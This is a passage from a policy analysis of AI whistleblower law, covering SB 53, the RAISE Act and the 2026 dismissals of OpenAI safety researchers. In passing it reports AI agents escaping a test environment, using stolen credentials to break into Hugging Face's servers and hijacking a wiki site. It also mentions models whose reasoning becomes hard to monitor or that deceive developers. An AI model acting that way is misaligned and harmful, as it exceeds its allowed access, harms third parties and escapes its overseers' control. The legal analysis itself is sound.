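The public letters don't explain the change either. In its July letter, CalChamber suggested a definition that kept contractors, but Wiener then removed them. Either somebody privately asked for more than CalChamber had asked for in writing, or Wiener's office went further on its own. Gandhi's account of pressure from companies makes a private request more likely, but he named no company and did not say that any had proposed the final wording.

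The Public Press also suggested that Wiener was unfamiliar with his own bill, because he said in November that he thought it protected employees who reported a concern "before or after" harm occurred. He was right about covered employees reporting a catastrophic risk. His failure to recall the amendments is better evidence that he had not followed every change closely, though he may also have had a political reason to say he did not remember them.

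### New York's general law

Bores, one of the New York bill's sponsors, gave a reason for dropping the whistleblower section. He said his office believed the state's Labor Law already covered "most (if not all) of the conduct" in the section, MultiState reported in the week the bill passed.

He was largely right, since section 740 already protected reports of dangers that break no law. But his explanation was more accurate in June 2025 than it is now. The bill he was defending made it illegal to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, including $1 billion in purely financial damage. Section 740 would have protected an employee who reported such a release, because the release would have violated the law. The final act dropped the ban, so employees can't rely on it for protection when they warn about purely financial disasters. He doesn't seem to have discussed this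 effect.

General law can't be the whole explanation, because section 740 had its present wording for more than three years before Bores introduced the employee section in March 2025. He must have changed his mind between then and June, perhaps because he took legal advice or was looking for parts of the bill he could give up with little loss. The sponsors dropped the audits at the same time, even though general law did not cover them, which suggests a broader effort to shrink the bill.

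The comparison with other states also suggests that general law made the section easier to remove but did not guarantee its removal. California fits this pattern, because its general statute did not protect reports of lawful dangers and its AI employees therefore had more to gain from a special section. But Illinois and Connecticut both passed an AI section despite their existing protections. Illinois already had a statute protecting some reports of lawful dangers, as Bullock and Arnold had pointed out, and CBIA said that Connecticut law already protected employees who raised public safety concerns.

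MultiState also notes that most of the major AI developers are in California, so New York's sponsors may have thought that omitting the section would affect few employees. This probably does not explain the omission, because the industry is not based in Illinois or Connecticut either, and in June 2025 SB 53 was still three months from passing.

### Hochul's rewrite

New York's final law has no employee section because the bill's sponsors removed it on 9 June 2025, not because Governor Hochul later replaced most of the bill. She formally received the bill on 9 December, six months after the removal, and signed it on 19 December.

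Hochul's proposal became public in early December. Lapowsky's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*, published in the AI publication Transformer, reported that she wanted to replace the bill's entire text with the language of California's law, with minimal changes. One of Lapowsky's sources described the message as "take it or leave it". Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) listed what the proposal removed, including the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. The list did not include employee protections because the bill no longer had any.

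Lobbying against the bill was intense by then. Leading the Future, a political fundraising group financed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had just launched an advertisement attacking Bores, who was running for Congress. One of Lapowsky's sources guessed that the group had scared Hochul. Her spokesperson denied that donations influenced her decisions, and Bores himself had recently held a fundraiser that brought in $250,000 for her campaign. The advertisement came too late to explain the deletion in June. Another industry group backed by Andreessen Horowitz spent more than $300,000 in 2025 opposing AI regulation in New York. It may have spent some of that before the deletion, but Lapowsky's account does not connect the spending to the employee section.

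Hochul's rewrite gave New York a second chance to protect employees, because a complete copy of California's law would have restored the protection. The final text follows California's transparency chapter but omits the Labor Code sections. It also omits CalCompute, which suggests that whoever drafted the replacement took only the SB 53 chapter that matched the RAISE Act's subject. That is an inference from the final text, but it seems more plausible than a deliberate decision to exclude employee protection. New York also had its own versions of both missing parts. Section 740 covered whistleblowers, and Empire AI, a computing project for researchers, had received $90 million in the 2025 state budget.

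No technical obstacle prevented New York from including employees. Its original bill put the employee section in the General Business Law beside the safety duties, and Illinois later fit California's employee provisions into a single act.

The sponsors could have asked Hochul to copy the missing sections, and they had an easy argument because she had chosen California's law as the model. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that in the negotiations they won requirements for companies to report incidents within 72 hours and explain in detail how they handle risks, along with a new state office to oversee the companies. They failed to get other provisions, such as the ban on unsafe releases. The article doesn't mention employee protection among the gains or the losses, so the sponsors may never have raised it. If Bores still believed that section 740 covered nearly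 everything, he had little reason to use his limited influence on a section he had already given up.

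## Whether the protection works in a real dispute

SB 53's employee protections have been in force since 1 January 2026, but no court seems to have interpreted them yet. The hardest test so far came that autumn, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers and accused them of mishandling sensitive information. Based on the public facts, SB 53 would probably not help them much, even if their account is entirely true.

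### The dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers. The company brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. METR published a detailed report in late August, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

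OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang around the end of September, and the Wall Street Journal broke the story on 1 October. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he and Balesni worked on the company's own investigation of the break-in, and that Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

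OpenAI said at the time that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and on 9 October it called the matter a "breach of trust". It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but it has not said publicly what each person did. Bloomberg reported that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

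According to reports later in the month, OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who worked at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research at the time (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). Redwood was not a complete outsider, because OpenAI had given it and METR six days of access after the Hugging Face break-in.

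The researchers replied on 8 October with a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They deny sharing confidential information outside the company and say their outside contacts fell within their jobs. Each also described what OpenAI had told them:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, orally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
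- Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. According to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.
- Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had opened an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting and its IT staff never acted on her request to remove it. She says she opened the email by accident and reported it within minutes.

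Balesni believes OpenAI punished all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. OpenAI disputes this, and there is too little public evidence to tell who is right.

### Whether they were covered employees

If California law governed all three contracts, the researchers would first have to show that they were responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

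Korbak and Balesni have a good case, because investigating how agents escaped from a test looks like assessing the risk that a model will evade its developer's control. Balesni also worked on commitments between companies to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring. This monitoring helps developers catch a model that is deceiving them, and some such deception counts as a critical safety incident.

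Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face break-in itself. This shouldn't count against the researchers, because what matters is the kind of risk they were responsible for. Someone can be responsible for preventing deaths even if the incident they were working on hurt nobody.

Wang's case depends on what her programmes were. A manager who organises tests for dangerous abilities is arguably managing the risk, but one who mostly handles hiring for the team probably isn't. OpenAI's records might show whether it regarded her as covered. If the company used annual notices to tell covered employees about their rights, it should have an acknowledgment from everyone it regarded as covered.

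### Whether they made a protected disclosure

The researchers' outside contacts are much harder to fit into SB 53, because METR and Redwood are not the attorney general or a federal authority, and neither had authority over OpenAI's staff. Charlie Bullock of LawAI said in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) that he knew of no law that protects disclosures to outside AI safety organisations, and that there probably shouldn't be one. He added that he had no firm opinion on the dismissals because he didn't know what the researchers had shared or with whom.

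OpenAI's invitation to METR makes no obvious difference. If talking to METR was Korbak's job, he has a good answer to an accusation that he broke company rules by doing it, but that does not make METR one of the recipients listed in section 1107.1.

The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have given him a slightly better argument. That draft counted some contractors as employees, and it protected reports to any employee with the power to investigate. An individual evaluator whom OpenAI had engaged to look into the break-in might have qualified as such an employee. Wiener's September amendments removed contractors, so this argument was no longer available.

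SB 53 is meant to help people check what AI companies publish, and outside evaluators depend on a company's staff to tell them where to look. But the law protects neither an evaluator who reports a problem to the authorities nor an employee who points the evaluator to the problem.

The researchers would do better to rely on what they said inside OpenAI. The commentary *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) reports Balesni's account that he worked with senior executives and the board to broker the commitment on keeping AI reasoning comprehensible. Koch leads AIWI, so this is a sympathetic account. Executives with authority over Balesni are permitted recipients. If he warned them that a particular model had become hard to monitor, and that this created a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, he probably made a protected disclosure.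 Arguing for a better policy in general probably wouldn't qualify.

The researchers published the letter of 8 October after losing their jobs, so it cannot have been the reason OpenAI dismissed them.

A different warning at OpenAI shows what a stronger case might look like. The New York Times reported that, months before the Hugging Face break-in, two employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. Constantin does not name the two employees, and it is unclear whether either was among the three OpenAI later dismissed.

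Those two employees seem to have taken their concern to the right people. A company lawyer could still argue that they had foreseen a break-in and not a catastrophe, since stealing another company's data falls far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The employees could avoid this argument if OpenAI's published safety framework had promised such monitoring, because breaking that promise would violate SB 53 and any employee could report the violation under section 1102.5.

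### Who would have to prove the reason

If a researcher showed that a protected disclosure probably contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

OpenAI would have to be far more specific in court than it has been in public. In Wang's case, for example, a judge might ask whether she reported the email within minutes and how the company had treated other staff who made similar mistakes. OpenAI's records may support the company on both points. It may have good reasons for saying little in public about former employees, so the lack of detail isn't evidence that its case is weak.

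But Korbak and Balesni's own account makes their case harder. Both say that OpenAI objected to how, or how much, they talked to outside organisations. If no law protects those conversations, OpenAI can lawfully dismiss an at-will employee over them. Proving that the conversations were the real reason would then help OpenAI argue that nothing the researchers said internally made any difference.

If a researcher cannot identify any protected disclosure, OpenAI does not have to prove anything under SB 53. The dismissal can be legal even if OpenAI was wrong about whether the researcher broke its rules, because an at-will employer may dismiss someone based on a mistaken belief.

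Other laws might apply. Section 1102.5 protects an employee if the company suspects they are about to report a violation to the government, and California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI the same week the dismissals became public. However, none of the three has said publicly that OpenAI suspected them of planning such a report.

A lawyer might also argue that the dismissals violated public policy, but would need to find a policy that favours talking to private evaluators. The obvious candidate is a weak one, a White House accord in which AI companies agreed to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Koch notes that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had signed it two days before the dismissals, but President Trump called its commitments "morally binding", which suggests that nobody intended a court to enforce them.

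### What has followed

As of early December 2026, none of the three seems to have announced a lawsuit or a formal complaint. They may still pursue claims, since an arbitration could go ahead without publicity and they have a year from their dismissal to complain to the Labor Commissioner. However, it is unclear whether the commissioner can hear a claim based only on section 1107.1.

Members of Congress responded sooner. On 29 October, Greg Casar of Texas and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman about OpenAI's decision to dismiss "apparent whistleblowers". They sent 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups or oversight bodies.

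Casar's group used "whistleblower" in its everyday sense, which is much broader than the legal one. The letter also cannot compel an answer, and omitting information from a reply to a letter is much less risky for a company than omitting it from a reply to a subpoena. The lawmakers complained that when OpenAI replied to an earlier letter from Casar on 31 August, it did not mention the two employees who had warned executives about monitoring.

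### The safety executive

OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety, according to Sayidali and colleagues. She had opposed a plan to allow AI-generated erotica on ChatGPT, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. OpenAI said she had sexually discriminated against a male colleague and that her departure was unrelated to the issues she had raised. She called the accusation "absolutely false".

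SB 53 probably did not protect her objections, whatever the real reason for her dismissal. Sexual content that reaches children can do serious harm, but it isn't one of the catastrophic risks the law lists. Some of her objections may also date from before the law took effect.

Section 1102.5 might have protected her if she had reasonable cause to believe that the plan would break a law, such as one protecting minors from sexual material. OpenAI could answer that an unlaunched product had not violated any law. New York's section 740 would probably have suited her better if she had worked in that state, because she would not have needed to identify a violation.

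Sayidali and colleagues write that almost nobody could prove that her dismissal from OpenAI was retaliation, but California law is less harsh than this suggests for someone who has made a protected report. She would not have to disprove the discrimination allegation. The short interval between her report and her dismissal would help her show a connection, and OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have dismissed her over the alleged discrimination alone. Her bigger problem is that her objections may not count as a protected report, so a court might never reach this stage.

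### The researcher who resigned from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 after three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pre-training, the first stage of building a large model. His resignation letter, posted on X, got more than 100 million views within days and led three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate to support the same legislation, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026).

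Coxon warned that AI could become too powerful for people to control. He was due to testify before the New York City Council on 5 October at the request of its speaker, Julie Menin, who had urged AI whistleblowers to come forward (The Straits Times, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, 2026). He is probably the "Anthropic whistleblower" whose testimony appears in a video accompanying CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026).

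He resigned, and these accounts do not suggest that Anthropic punished him, so he may never need legal protection. But if Anthropic shut him out of a future share sale because of what he had said, SB 53 would probably not help him. The law doesn't protect statements to the public, its list of recipients doesn't include city councils, and it may not cover people who speak up only after leaving.

Section 1102.5 protects employees who testify before a public body, but only if their testimony is about violations of law. New York's section 740 looks more promising, since it covers former employees and reports to local legislators. But a court might find that a general warning about losing control of AI doesn't describe a specific danger. Unless Coxon had worked in New York, he would also need a closer connection to the state than a single appearance at a hearing.

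Coxon may be free to speak more because of his contract than because of any statute. Anthropic said in 2024 that it had stopped putting non-disparagement terms in its standard severance agreements. He can criticise the company, though he presumably still has to keep its secrets.

His example could also influence people who are deciding where to take a concern. A letter on X, which neither state's law protects, quickly drew senators' attention. A report to the attorney general is protected, but the person who files it may never learn whether anyone acted on it.

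### What the state can do with a report

Staff on the California attorney general's hotline can fairly easily refer a call to another authority if the caller reports illegal conduct. If the company has done something dangerous but legal, there may be no authority with the power to stop it.

*Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) reviews the American rules that might apply. The table combines its findings with the penalties in SB 53.

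| What the employee reports | Who could act | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| A large developer made a false statement about catastrophic risk | California's attorney general | A penalty of up to $1 million |
| A company misled customers about how safe its system is | Federal Trade Commission | A case for unfair or deceptive practices |
| A listed company hid a cybersecurity incident that matters to investors | Securities and Exchange Commission | Action for failing to disclose it within four business days of judging it material |
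| A company exposed personal data | State authorities, under breach laws | Notices to the people affected |
| A test produced an alarming result, but nobody was harmed and the company said nothing false | Nobody has a clear power to intervene | Possibly nothing |

The last row describes the situation that worried the signatories of the "right to warn" letter.

The attorney general can still seek information. Around 1 October, Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in a wider investigation of security breaches and other dangers involving the company's models, Nolan reported. He was able to do so even though SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face break-in. LawAI doubts that the attorney general has a clear mandate. This seems right about stopping a dangerous release, but too pessimistic about finding out what happened.

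An employee's report could help investigators in an inquiry like this decide which documents to request. If covered employees still at OpenAI report a catastrophic danger to Bonta's office, section 1107.1 protects that disclosure. Nolan's account does not connect the subpoena to any employee's report or to the dismissals.

California may also change the law. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Pho reported that Wiener said it was a mistake to settle for a law that did not cover the break-in.

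Legislators could extend protection to more employees without changing the rules on retaliation. If they widened the definition of a critical safety incident to include break-ins that hurt nobody, more security staff would clearly count as covered employees. But SB 53 defines the term twice, so legislators would have to amend the definition in the Labor Code as well as the one in the transparency chapter.

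### What Carnegie found about implementation

In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study published on 10 November 2026, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) consider how California should carry out SB 53. They think the state's early decisions will shape how it manages AI risks for years. These include which companies to cover, how detailed their safety frameworks should be, and how officials should sort through information about incidents. They call SB 53 a "critical first step" but find that California still needs more capacity to evaluate AI systems and must make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

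The study's summary focuses on what companies disclose and how governments verify it, and does not mention employees' reports. The omission is a little surprising because the study's lead writer, Scott Singer, was also a lead writer of the 2025 report by Newsom's experts, which did discuss employees' reports.

Employee reports are also hard to sort. Suppose the hotline receives an anonymous two-line message that a model "failed the bio evals" and that the company plans to release it on Friday. Someone has to work out within days what this means, whether it is credible and whom to call, without the contact name and phone number that come with a company's incident report.

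Several of the study's contributors know the subject well but have since moved to organisations with a direct interest in these decisions. Michael Chen now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised the project, has joined OpenAI.

### The first official count

SB 53 requires the attorney general to send the legislature and the governor an annual report on covered employees' disclosures, starting on 1 January 2027. The report must present the information in aggregate, without identifying anyone, and leave out details that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

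The first report may not reveal much. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so even a short description of a disclosure could show insiders which company it came from and perhaps who made it. The safest report would give little more than the total number of disclosures.

That total will also miss many reports. It includes only covered employees' disclosures that the attorney general has reviewed, so it should exclude warnings that went only to a manager or a federal agency. It may also exclude a product engineer's report of a false safety claim under section 1102.5, because the engineer isn't a covered employee.

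Most concerns probably start inside the company, where SB 53 requires even less public disclosure. Large frontier developers don't have to publish how many reports their anonymous channels receive, though they can choose to. Senator Warren and Representative Trahan asked OpenAI for a similar number in 2024.

### What a low number would mean

A low number of reports could mean that AI companies have few serious problems, or that their employees are afraid to report them. Suppose 100 covered employees each see a danger they could report in one year, and 5% report it. In another year, 10 see one and half report it. The attorney general would receive five reports in both years, although 95 employees stayed silent in the first year and five in the second.

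Employees may also stay silent because they don't know whether the law covers them or because they doubt that officials could do anything. A high number of reports would be ambiguous too, since it might reflect more danger or more trust in the hotline.

The researchers' letter said that the dismissals, and the way OpenAI communicated them, were making current employees afraid to speak. The researchers have an obvious interest in saying so, and OpenAI rejects their explanation of why it dismissed them. But colleagues can become more cautious without knowing who is right. An employee who hears that OpenAI checked people's personal phones may hesitate to contact anyone outside the company, including the attorney general.

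Figures over time would help separate these explanations. If a company's internal reports dropped sharply after October 2026 while its rate of safety incidents stayed the same, fear would be a more likely cause than better safety. Employees could also say in anonymous surveys whether they had seen something reportable and kept quiet.

Another check is to look at incidents that outsiders discovered. OpenAI reportedly knew for months that its agents had hijacked a German wiki site, but disclosed this only after independent researchers found it. Investigators could ask whether any employees who knew used the internal channel or the state's hotline, and why the others did not. The answers would be better evidence of how well the protection works than the annual total.
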